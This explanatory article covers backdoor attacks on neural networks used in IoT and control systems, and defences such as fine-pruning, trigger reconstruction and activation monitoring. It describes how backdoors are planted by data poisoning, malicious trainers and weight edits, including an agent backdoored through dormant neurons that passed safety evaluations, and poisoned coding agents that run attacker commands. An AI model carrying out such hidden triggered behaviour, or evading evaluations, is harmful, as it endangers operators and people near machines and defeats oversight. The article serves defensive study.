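# Backdoor attacks on AI in IoT and control systems: detection by pruning and neuron-activation monitoring

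## What a backdoor in a machine-learning model is, and how it reaches a control system

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input pattern or situation, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Some titles and product names call it a "Trojan". Researchers first studied backdoors in programs that recognise images, where the harm is a wrong label. Engineers now also use or test machine-learning models to raise alarms in power grids and factories, to steer vehicles and robot arms, and to guard networks of cameras, meters, sensors and other connected devices (the "Internet of Things", or IoT). A wrong output in these systems can damage equipment or hurt people.

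### Neurons, layers and training

Most of these models are neural networks, which are made of small calculations called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and another fixed number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation.

A widely used activation function replaces every negative sum with zero. Suppose a neuron in a car's controller receives the speed in metres per second and the gap to the car ahead in metres, with weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −10. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the sum is 20 − 30 − 10 = −20, so the activation is zero. At 30 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres, the sum and the activation are both 15. The activation is zero in normal traffic and rises above zero only when the car is fast and very close to the next one. A neuron is called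 dormant if its activation is at or near zero on clean inputs (inputs without a trigger). Real networks have thousands or millions of neurons, and few are as easy to interpret as this one.

Neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as its inputs. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer *i* computes

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

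where a_i is the list of activations in that layer, w_i holds the weights, b_i the biases, and φ is the simple function. The input itself is a_0. In a classifier the last layer gives a probability for each possible label. In a controller, the program that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, valves or brakes, it gives the commands.

The training program sets the network's weights by running many examples with known answers through the network, measuring how far the outputs are from those answers (the "loss"), adjusting the weights to reduce the total loss, and repeating. Many controllers instead learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good outcomes. The resulting rule for choosing the next action is called the policy. Either way, nobody writes the rules down, and they are hard to work out from the weights afterwards, so an engineer can't review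 a few million weights the way they would review a conventional control program line by line.

### From BadNets to a working definition

Gu and colleagues at New York University published one of the first demonstrations of a backdoor in a neural network. They started from a thought experiment with two networks, one doing the real task and the other only detecting the trigger, and a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker cannot normally deliver this design, because the customer decides how many layers and neurons the model has. The trigger detector therefore has to fit inside the weights of the ordinary network, and their experiments showed that it can.

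BadNets describes backdoor attacks on networks that recognise handwritten digits and US traffic signs. The traffic-sign network mistook stop signs with a trigger on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, for speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoor remained after the US network was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might do to save on computing. The retrained network's accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture.

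Their definition assumes that the customer tests the delivered network on clean inputs and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target. A backdoored network reaches that target but gives a different answer from an honestly trained network when the input contains the trigger.

A backdoored model stays accurate on clean inputs, which sets it apart from cruder sabotage. Gu and colleagues compare their attack with earlier work by Shen and colleagues, in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a network misclassify one target class 99% of the time. Any decent test would have exposed that network, so nobody would have put it into service. A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered to exploit a flaw in an honestly trained model. An attacker using adversarial examples has to find an existing weakness, whereas one planting a backdoor picks the trigger in advance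 and can pick one that looks innocent.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set out the two numbers that most experiments report. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered:

poisoning rate = poisoned samples / (poisoned samples + clean samples)

With 500 altered images among 50,000, the poisoning rate is 1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, because a model can label a picture of a dog "dog" without being affected by the trigger.

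A poisoning rate well below one half can be enough to plant a backdoor because the training loss is the sum of two parts, one for the clean samples and one for the poisoned ones. A network with enough capacity can make both parts small at once by producing correct outputs for clean inputs and the attacker's chosen outputs for triggered ones.

More testing doesn't help much either. If the trigger appears by chance in one in a million clean-looking inputs, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 99% chance of missing it.

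### Three ways in

In a **data-poisoning** attack, the attacker can alter some of the training data but has no control over the network's design or the course of training. Guo and colleagues call this partial control. The attacker may also be able to set the labels on the altered samples, or may have to leave that to the honest trainer. The defender is the trainer, who has the samples, the training run and the finished weights but doesn't know which samples are poisoned. Checksums on a downloaded dataset don't help identify them. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* explains that a checksum confirms only that the file matches what the source published, so data poisoned before publication passes the check.

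Poisoned training data can arrive by routes that the owner does not think of as a supply chain. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies AI agents, which are language models that browse the web or use software tools. Developers often train these agents further on records of the agents' own work. An attacker could plant a backdoor by controlling a fraction of those records, or by placing instructions on web pages that the collection process would later pick up. Industrial plants are similarly exposed if their attack detectors continue to learn while in service. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, poisoned such neural-network detectors using both synthetic and real plant data. Their attack used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but a backdoor would enter the same way.

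Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many organisations hire someone else to do it or start from a downloaded model. An attacker who supplies the model controls the data, the labels, the loss function and every setting. The defender cannot see the training but, according to Guo and colleagues, still has a set of clean test inputs, the inputs and outputs of the model in use, and in some cases its weights and activations. They call a defence "white-box" if it needs access to the weights or activations and "black-box" if it does not. Pruning and activation monitoring are both white-box, so an operator who reaches a model only through a vendor's cloud service, or buys it sealed inside a device, cannot use either without the vendor's help.

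An attacker without training data can still insert a backdoor by changing the stored weights of a trained model or an update to it. Guo and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2022 as a less common scenario but did not examine it further. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) described a version that required knowledge of the victim network's architecture but not its weights, and that worked with physical triggers.

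Microsoft researchers have since put a backdoor into a capable AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, in a demonstration named Lazarus (Microsoft, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, 2026). *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the edited neurons were dormant and that the agent still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Dormant neurons are also the ones that pruning targets.

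This attacker needs write access to the weights, which could come from a hijacked account, a compromised development pipeline or a storage system. The defender may have a clean original to compare against, which the victim of a malicious trainer never has. Ordinary fine-tuning (a short further round of training) shifts weights broadly, while an implant of this kind makes large changes in a few places, so a comparison can reveal it. AI agents that the researchers used to audit the weights could also spot suspicious edits, but did so reliably only with the original. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

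### What changes when the model runs a machine

Nearly all of the early research dealt with classifiers. Guo and colleagues restricted their survey to image and video classification because most of the literature was on those tasks. A controller differs from a classifier in ways that affect both the attack and the defence.

A model in a control system usually produces continuous outputs. A tester can count the wrong labels from a traffic-sign classifier, but a speed controller has no labels to count. It might command an acceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared where 0.2 would have been right. Both values are ordinary, and 0.7 would be correct in some other situation. The attack success rate therefore needs a physical definition, such as the share of triggered runs that end in a collision. A filter that rejects impossible commands will not help if the attacker uses only possible ones.

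A controller also works in a closed loop, where each command changes what the sensors read next. Ben Khelifa (2026), in *Cyber Security in IoT/IIoT and AI Integration*, describes the same cycle of sensing, analysing and acting as the core of automated IoT systems, and gives the example of a smart factory that automatically shuts down an overheating machine. Errors build up in a loop, whereas a classifier's error on one image has no effect on the next. An extra 0.5 metres per second squared for four seconds leaves a car 2 metres per second too fast and 4 metres too far forward, which may be the whole gap in dense traffic. A sound controller would correct for the shrinking gap, but a backdoored one keeps issuing the attacker's command for as long as the trigger lasts, and its commands may keep the machine in the state that counts as the trigger.

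This also makes defence harder. Removing neurons from a classifier might lower its accuracy by a percentage point, and the owner can decide whether that is acceptable. Removing them from a controller slightly changes every command, and the owner can find out whether the machine still runs smoothly only by testing the controller in the loop.

On a traffic sign, the trigger is a sticker, a foreign object that a person could notice. For a controller, it can be a physical state, such as a certain combination of speed, position and distance to the vehicle in front. Each sensor value is normal, but the combination almost never occurs by itself. Researchers call such a rare arrangement of ordinary elements an in-distribution trigger. A defender who looks for strange patches in the input will not find any. The attacker may also not need access to the machine during the attack, if driving another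 car nearby in a particular way is enough to create the trigger.

A triggered backdoor may look like a malfunction from the control room, since the operator loses control of the machine in both cases. But a malfunction happens by chance, while an attacker chooses what the backdoor does and what triggers it, and can set it off at the worst moment. Failure statistics from normal operation are therefore of little use for estimating the risk.

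Researchers have only recently tested backdoor attacks and defences on real industrial equipment. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined both on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm, in a study they call preliminary. They tested whether the defences worked and measured how much delay they added. Delay can determine whether a defence is practical on a production line, since one that responds after the arm has moved is of little use.

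### Where such models already run, and what the agencies advise

The best official overview of AI in control systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries. The agencies use "operational technology" to mean computers that monitor or move physical things, as opposed to office systems.

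The agencies report that some modern programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and conveyor belts, execute lightweight pre-trained models. These models detect local anomalies, balance loads or help keep the process in a known safe state. Equipment makers also build models into their devices, for example to predict changes in a power grid's frequency. Ben Khelifa describes IoT cameras that recognise a particular person and trigger a response on their own, whereas older cameras only streamed video. The agencies also list autonomous driving among the common uses of machine learning.

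These examples include no named plant or product, and the term "predictive model" covers simpler methods as well as neural networks. They still show that trained models are used close to the physical process, and that the operator often did not train them.

In that situation, CISA and its partners focus mostly on the vendor. Operators should have vendors state how AI is built into a product, supply a software bill of materials (a list of its components), and explain the models' supply chain, including where the models are hosted. A vendor who learns that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell the customer. Operators should also be able to switch AI features off.

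The rest of the agencies' advice limits harm whatever its cause. They want operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, define thresholds for safe behaviour, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and they warn that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them." That warning applies well to a backdoor in a closed loop, but it also points to a weakness in the advice, because a human in the loop is little protection against a command that does its damage within a second or two.

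A second joint document covers the AI supply chain in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026, and agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-signed it. It is the one that NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, also distributes. Here the agencies do name backdoors, under the heading "backdoor poisoning", and list measures against tampered models: trusted sources, digital signatures, a register of approved model versions, and repeated performance tests.

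NCSC-NZ and its partners also list pruning and fine-tuning as ways to disrupt malicious content hidden in a model, "often at the cost of performance". They expect these methods to reduce some poisoning attacks, but give no figures for the reduction or the lost performance. They also recommend monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, which is a separate technique from recording its neuron activations. The document is not specific to control systems, so operators have to work out for themselves how much lost performance a valve or a brake can tolerate.

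### The record of real incidents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a backdoor in a model that runs a working plant, vehicle or IoT device. In the cases in the research literature, researchers planted the backdoors themselves as experiments. Backdoors may still exist in working systems without being reported, because one that nobody has triggered causes no incident, and investigators might well attribute an accident caused by a backdoor to a fault.

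The nearest reports come from other kinds of software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can make coding agents (AI systems that write and execute programs) run an attacker's commands. It does not report a break-in at a factory or a utility. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the Lazarus technique when it published the demonstration.

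There is firmer evidence that people attack the supply chain. NCSC-NZ and its partners cite joint reporting which confirmed that hostile actors already poison AI training data, and 2025 research which found that malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. Those files mostly carry ordinary malware that runs when somebody loads the model, and a scanner has at least some chance of recognising it because it is code. A backdoor in the weights contains no code, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears. Still, somebody who can get a malicious file onto a sharing platform could presumably get a backdoored model there too.

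An owner who can inspect a model's internals can look for a backdoor among its neurons. Pruning removes neurons that seem to do nothing on clean inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Activation monitoring leaves the network intact, records its activations while it runs, and flags inputs that produce unusual patterns.

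## Pruning tested on image and speech recognisers

In the BadNets experiments, inputs with a trigger activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean inputs. A year later, two of the three BadNets researchers helped turn this observation into a defence in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018). The team reasoned that a network must have had spare neurons if it learned a hidden task without getting worse at its intended one. If the hidden task uses those neurons, the owner can remove them without knowing the trigger.

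### The procedure

The defender needs the trained network, a way to read its activations, and a set of labelled clean inputs that the attacker has not touched. The defender runs these inputs through the network and averages each neuron's activation over them. For neuron *j* and clean inputs x_1 to x_n, the average is

ā_j = (a_j(x_1) + a_j(x_2) + … + a_j(x_n)) / n

The defender then removes the neuron with the lowest average activation by fixing its output at zero, and measures the network's accuracy on clean inputs. The defender repeats this with the neuron that has the next lowest average until accuracy has dropped by more than a fixed limit, which Liu and colleagues set at 4%. The procedure takes little compute because it doesn't require training the network.

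They pruned only the last convolutional layer in each network. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors across its input, and each detector counts as one neuron here. Late layers respond to rarer and more specific features than early ones, so removing a neuron from a late layer changes the network's behaviour more.

In a hypothetical example, a network with a layer of ten neurons has a clean accuracy of 98% and an attack success rate of 99% before pruning.

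| Neurons removed | Average activation of the latest one, clean inputs | Same neuron, triggered inputs | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 98% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 5.3 | 98% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 96% | 2% |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 91% | 1% |

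The first three neurons contribute to neither task, so removing them changes nothing. The fourth and fifth are almost inactive on clean inputs but strongly active when the trigger is present, and removing them destroys the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. From the sixth neuron on, pruning harms the normal task. The seventh removal leaves accuracy 7 points below its starting value, which is past the limit, so the defender restores that neuron and keeps the network with six neurons removed. Liu and colleagues saw roughly these three phases in all three of their test systems.

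### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

The test systems reproduced attacks that other researchers had published. One was a face recogniser trained to recognise 1,283 people from 100 images each. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network identified anyone wearing them as one chosen person. To poison the training data, the team added the sunglasses to images of 180 of the people. The network recognised 97.8% of clean faces, and the attack worked every time.

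The speech recogniser identified spoken digits. Its trigger was a noise pattern that made the network report the next digit up, so it reported a spoken three as a four. The team added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones. Accuracy on clean recordings was 99%, and the attack success rate was 77%.

The last network found road signs in pictures and sorted them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a Post-it note, as in BadNets, but any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The training data included a poisoned copy of every image, so the poisoning rate was 50%. Clean accuracy was only 85%, and the network made some mistakes without any trigger. To allow for those, the team defined the attack success rate as

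1 − (accuracy on signs with the trigger / accuracy on clean signs)

which came to 99.2%.

Pruning alone, with the 4% limit, cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. In each network, the rate fell steeply once the team had removed somewhere between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point, which gives an idea of how much spare capacity a backdoor can use in a network of this kind.

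These three attackers had not prepared for pruning, but an attacker who expects it can train the network in a way that defeats it. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the face recogniser, clean accuracy fell below 23% before pruning had any effect on the attack. On spoken digits, reducing the attack success rate to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. On traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed high despite pruning.

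### Fine-pruning

In response, the team combined pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning takes more computing than pruning but much less than training a network from scratch. AlexNet, the network design used in the speech recogniser, took less than an hour to fine-tune, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

Fine-tuning by itself has a blind spot, which follows from how training works. At each step, the training program changes a weight *w* by

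Δw = −η · e · φ′(s) · a_in

Here η is the step size, *e* measures how strongly the neuron's output affected the error, *s* is the sum inside the neuron, φ′(s) is the slope of the activation function at that sum, and a_in is the number that the weight multiplies. In these networks the activation is zero for every negative sum, so the slope there is zero too. If a neuron is dormant on a clean input, Δw is therefore zero. If it is dormant on every clean input, fine-tuning on clean data won't change its weights. The weights that carry its output to the next layer don't change either, because for them a_in is the dormant neuron's activation, which is zero.

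Pruning removes these neurons. Fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy and changes the remaining neurons. It can alter any that serve both the normal task and the backdoor, which pruning could not have removed without harming the normal task. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| System and attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
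| Faces, ordinary attack | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Digits, ordinary attack | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Digits, attacker expects pruning | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attacker expects pruning | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

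Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on traffic signs. The success rate of an ordinary attack on spoken digits was 2% after fine-pruning, compared with 43.5% after fine-tuning.

In the first row, fine-tuning alone eliminated the ordinary attack on faces. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation above, because fine-tuning should not be able to remove a backdoor that sits only in dormant neurons. Perhaps the neurons that responded to the sunglasses also responded slightly to some clean faces, enough for fine-tuning to change them.

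Traffic sign recognition is the case closest to a control system, and there the attack still had a 29% success rate after fine-pruning. By the team's definition, this means the repaired network correctly read about 62% of signs with a Post-it note, compared with 87% of clean signs. Before the repair, it correctly read fewer than 1% of the signs with a note. Liu and colleagues point out that this attack is easier because any misreading counts as a success. That is a fair caveat when comparing the result with those for the other two systems, but missing a stop sign is dangerous whichever wrong label the network chooses.

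Against an attacker who expects pruning, fine-tuning alone does nearly as well as fine-pruning on two of the three systems. Liu and colleagues still argue for pruning, because if the defender only fine-tuned, the attacker would go back to the ordinary attack. They score the defender by clean accuracy minus attack success rate. On spoken digits, fine-pruning is the better choice against either attack, scoring 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, compared with 0.555 and 0.468 for fine-tuning alone.

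They note that all three networks were convolutional and used the same activation function, so the results may not carry over to other designs, such as the recurrent networks that process sequences. They also cannot guarantee that fine-tuning removes every backdoor, because it starts from weights the attacker chose, and the attacker might have chosen weights from which the backdoor survives. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would strengthen the defence. With enough noise, this amounts to training from scratch, which certainly removes the backdoor, but they leave open how much noise is enough.

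### What the defender cannot see

In the ten-neuron example, the defender can measure only the clean activations and the clean accuracy. Between the third removal and the fifth, the attack success rate drops from 99% to 2% while the clean accuracy stays at 98%, so the defender cannot tell when the backdoor has disappeared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defender cannot work out how many neurons to remove without knowing the backdoor. Under the 4% limit, the defender keeps pruning until clean accuracy suffers, hoping that the backdoor will have gone by then. In their traffic-sign test, about a third of the attack remained.

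For the same reason, pruning does not show that a network had a backdoor. Networks without backdoors also have dormant neurons, and engineers had already been pruning them for years to save computing time. After pruning, the owner doesn't know whether a backdoor was removed, survived, or never existed. A utility needs a different method to find out whether a supplier planted one.

Pruning a network as a precaution can lower its accuracy even when the network was clean. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this loss in *TARE*. For each backdoored image classifier, they trained a second one by the same recipe but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor, and ran the same defences on both. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of these second classifiers by 1.05 percentage points on average. In another of their experiments, a clean model lost 3.79 points when the defender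 had only 1% of the clean data, and 0.28 points with all of it. The owner of a bought-in model usually has little of the original data, so the loss would be nearer 3.79 points.

The lack of a signal for when to stop pruning also distorts published results. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), a later rule, disturbs the weights slightly and removes the neurons whose disturbance does the most harm. Many researchers test such rules with BackdoorBench, a shared collection of attacks and defences. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench chooses ANP's cut-off using the attack success rate on the test set, which no real defender has. With a cut-off rule that did not use this information, the accuracy lost by a clean twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

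Even clean accuracy, the one measure the defender has, can hide damage to individual classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared the accuracy on each class before and after a repair. On German traffic signs, fine-pruning cut the BadNets attack's success rate to 0% and raised overall accuracy by 0.94 points, but accuracy on the worst-hit sign fell by almost 11 points. If the 43 signs are equally common, losing 11 points on one lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, which small gains on the others easily offset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ANP lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points and accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52. A defender can detect such damage by checking every class separately, provided there are enough clean examples of each.

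### Reconstructing the trigger before pruning

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tries to reconstruct the trigger to determine whether a network has a backdoor and when to stop pruning. It relies on a backdoor reducing the change needed to make the network output the target label. Making a clean traffic-sign network classify every picture as "speed limit" takes large changes to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if "speed limit" is the target of a backdoor.

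For each label *y* in turn, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m* that says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small if the network *f* gives the altered pictures the label *y*. The second is small if the mask covers little of the picture, and λ sets the balance between the two.

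This produces one candidate trigger per label. The defender then checks whether any candidate is unusually small by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A result above 2 for a candidate smaller than the median counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose the median size is 100, the median distance is 15, and one label has a candidate of size 15. The result for that label is (100 − 15) / (1.4826 × 15), or about 3.8, so the defender would suspect it.

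Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The backdoored networks all scored above 3, and the clean ones all scored below 2. The method also flagged labels that were not targets, 23 on one face recogniser and one on another. The search took 14.6 seconds per label on a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total, and a shortcut reduced the time by three quarters. On traffic signs, the check stopped working when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture.

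A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can use it to choose directly which neurons to prune. Wang and colleagues ran clean pictures through the network with and without the reconstructed trigger, ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed, and pruned those with the largest differences first. They stopped when the reconstructed trigger no longer worked, a signal that the procedure of Liu and colleagues lacks.

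On German traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 points. The top 1% of neurons could run the backdoor on their own, but removing only those would not have stopped it, because lower-ranked neurons could then run it. The results depended heavily on which layer was pruned. On one face recogniser, pruning the second-to-last layer lowered accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought the attack success rate below 1% on all four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, while removing at most 8% of the neurons and lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

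The method did much worse on Trojan Square, a backdoored face recogniser that another group built with a different technique. After the team pruned 30% of the network's neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The reconstructed trigger was a smaller pattern that caused the same misbehaviour through partly different neurons. A defender would have seen the stopping signal and wrongly concluded that the network was nearly clean.

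The reconstructed trigger was more useful for retraining. Wang and colleagues added it to some clean pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained each network on them for one pass through the data. The real trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less on all six networks. Retraining on clean pictures alone left it above 93% on the four BadNets-style networks. One of those four was a face recogniser. Liu and colleagues had reached 0% by fine-tuning a recogniser of the same general design, trained on the same collection of faces. They used a different trigger and trained until the network stopped improving, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results. Either way, a defender cannot rely on the 0% in the first row of their table.

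Wang and colleagues also used the suspect neurons for an early form of activation monitoring. The defender leaves these neurons in place, measures their average activation on each input, and rejects the input if the average exceeds a threshold. In the six networks, triggered pictures activated the neurons several times more strongly than clean ones did. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered pictures on the BadNets-style networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two networks from the other group.

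### Choosing neurons by largest activation or by weight size

If a trigger makes some neurons unusually active, a defender could prune the most active neurons instead of the most dormant ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on a traffic-sign classifier. They compared several ways of summarising the activations in the last convolutional layer, and the maximum best separated clean pictures from triggered ones. So they set the first pruning cut-off at the highest activation that clean pictures produced, about 32, then lowered it step by step.

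Pruning at a cut-off of 7 reduced the attack success rate from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy by 1.7 points. At a cut-off of 6, the attack success rate was 43.0%, but clean accuracy had dropped from 96.9% to 91.4%. The attack remained usable at both settings, and lowering the cut-off further quickly reduces accuracy because highly active neurons often contribute to correct recognition.

The size of a neuron's weights can also help identify a backdoor. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, so neurons that matter little to the task end up with small ones. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) found that backdoor neurons have larger weights than their contribution to clean accuracy would justify, because part of the weight serves the trigger. They also found that some neurons contribute to both the normal task and the backdoor,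 so neurons can't always be separated into backdoor and normal ones.

Their method first trains the network briefly to get worse at its normal task, which shrinks the normal neurons faster than the backdoor ones. It then looks for neurons with large weights that it can remove without reducing accuracy, while protecting the neurons that matter most for clean inputs. They tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 1% of the training data as clean samples. It reduced the attack success rate to 4.0% on average, compared with 14.3% for ANP and 7.6% for reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which also makes the network unlearn its normal task to expose the backdoor. The original fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 60.2% and a clean accuracy of only 84.4%.

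These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the newer methods work. Li and colleagues tuned the competing defences for the best result against the different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. Their own method was also less effective when the attacker had poisoned fewer images. With 250 poisoned images instead of 5,000, it left 10.4% of the attack and lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 85.8%.

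### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of pruning rules, reports a very different ranking. It tested seven pruning rules and three fine-tuning defences on 288 cases, which combined eight attacks, four network designs, three poisoning rates and three image sets, including one of German traffic signs. It also varied the number of clean images per class available to the defender. The table gives the median attack success rate after the defence, followed by the median share of accuracy lost, for six of the ten defences.

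| Defence | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning (2018) | 29.5% / 3.2% | 6.0% / 6.2% | 12.4% / 0.4% |
| ANP | 51.4% / 0% | 25.2% / 0% | 16.7% / 0% |
| RNP | 71.1% / 0% | 80.6% / 0% | 80.6% / 0% |
| Invertible masks (their own) | 5.6% / 17.3% | 4.7% / 9.8% | 4.2% / 6.5% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 4.6% / 19.0% | 4.8% / 3.6% | 3.3% / 0% |
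| SAU (fine-tuning) | 1.9% / 23.5% | 2.0% / 11.6% | 2.3% / 4.5% |

No later pruning rule except the team's own had a lower median attack success rate than fine-pruning at any amount of clean data. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) had similarly concluded in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a benchmark of sixteen defences, that later pruning rules rarely gave consistent improvements over fine-pruning.

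The 2025 method learns two opposite ways of pruning the same network. One removes the suspected backdoor neurons, and the other keeps them and removes neurons that the normal task needs. The second version helps the defender find image changes that trigger the backdoor, and the first must then withstand those changes. The method works well, but with two images per class the network loses 17% of its accuracy. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM removes slightly more of the attack with no loss of accuracy in the median case, so a defender with plenty of clean data has little reason to prefer pruning.

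This benchmark and the one by Li and colleagues disagree sharply. RNP left 7.6% of the attacks in one and a median of 80.6% in the other, while fine-pruning did badly in the first and quite well in the second. Differences in settings, attacks and network designs are more likely causes than the amount of clean data, because Li and colleagues used about 50 images per class, which lies between two of the amounts in the table. In both papers, the best pruning rule overall was the team's own new one.

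Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Fine-pruning was the third most common method used for comparison in those papers. How well a defence worked varied substantially with the set-up. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. Few papers reported how much time or memory a defence needs, which an operator with small industrial computers would want to know first.

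A repaired network can also have a low attack success rate and still misclassify triggered pictures. If it reads a stop sign with a sticker as "no overtaking" instead of the attacker's "speed limit 80", the attack counts as failed, but the car still doesn't stop. Dunnett and colleagues measured this with a separate score, which is 0 when the repaired network handles triggered pictures correctly. With 100 clean images per class, the median score was 36.7 for fine-pruning, 15.5 for FT-SAM and 21.2 for their own method.

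The median figures also hide large differences between attacks. In the *TARE* experiments, Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as cleared if the attack success rate was 5% or lower after the defence. Fine-pruning cleared the BadNets backdoor, a small visible patch, in all 11 runs. The team also tested fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and a variant of fine-tuning on four other attacks, most of which change the whole picture slightly, for instance with a faint overlay or a reflection. The three defences cleared the backdoor in one of 69 attempts. This is the most damaging result for fine-pruning, because these attacks are not unusual and were not designed specifically to defeat it.

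Even for BadNets, the defences' success depended on how the network had been trained. Training programs normally adjust a network in smaller and smaller steps towards the end. When Xu and colleagues trained the backdoored networks without shrinking the steps, the same three defences removed 15 of 33 backdoors, compared with all 33 before. Somebody who buys a finished network would probably not know which way it was trained.

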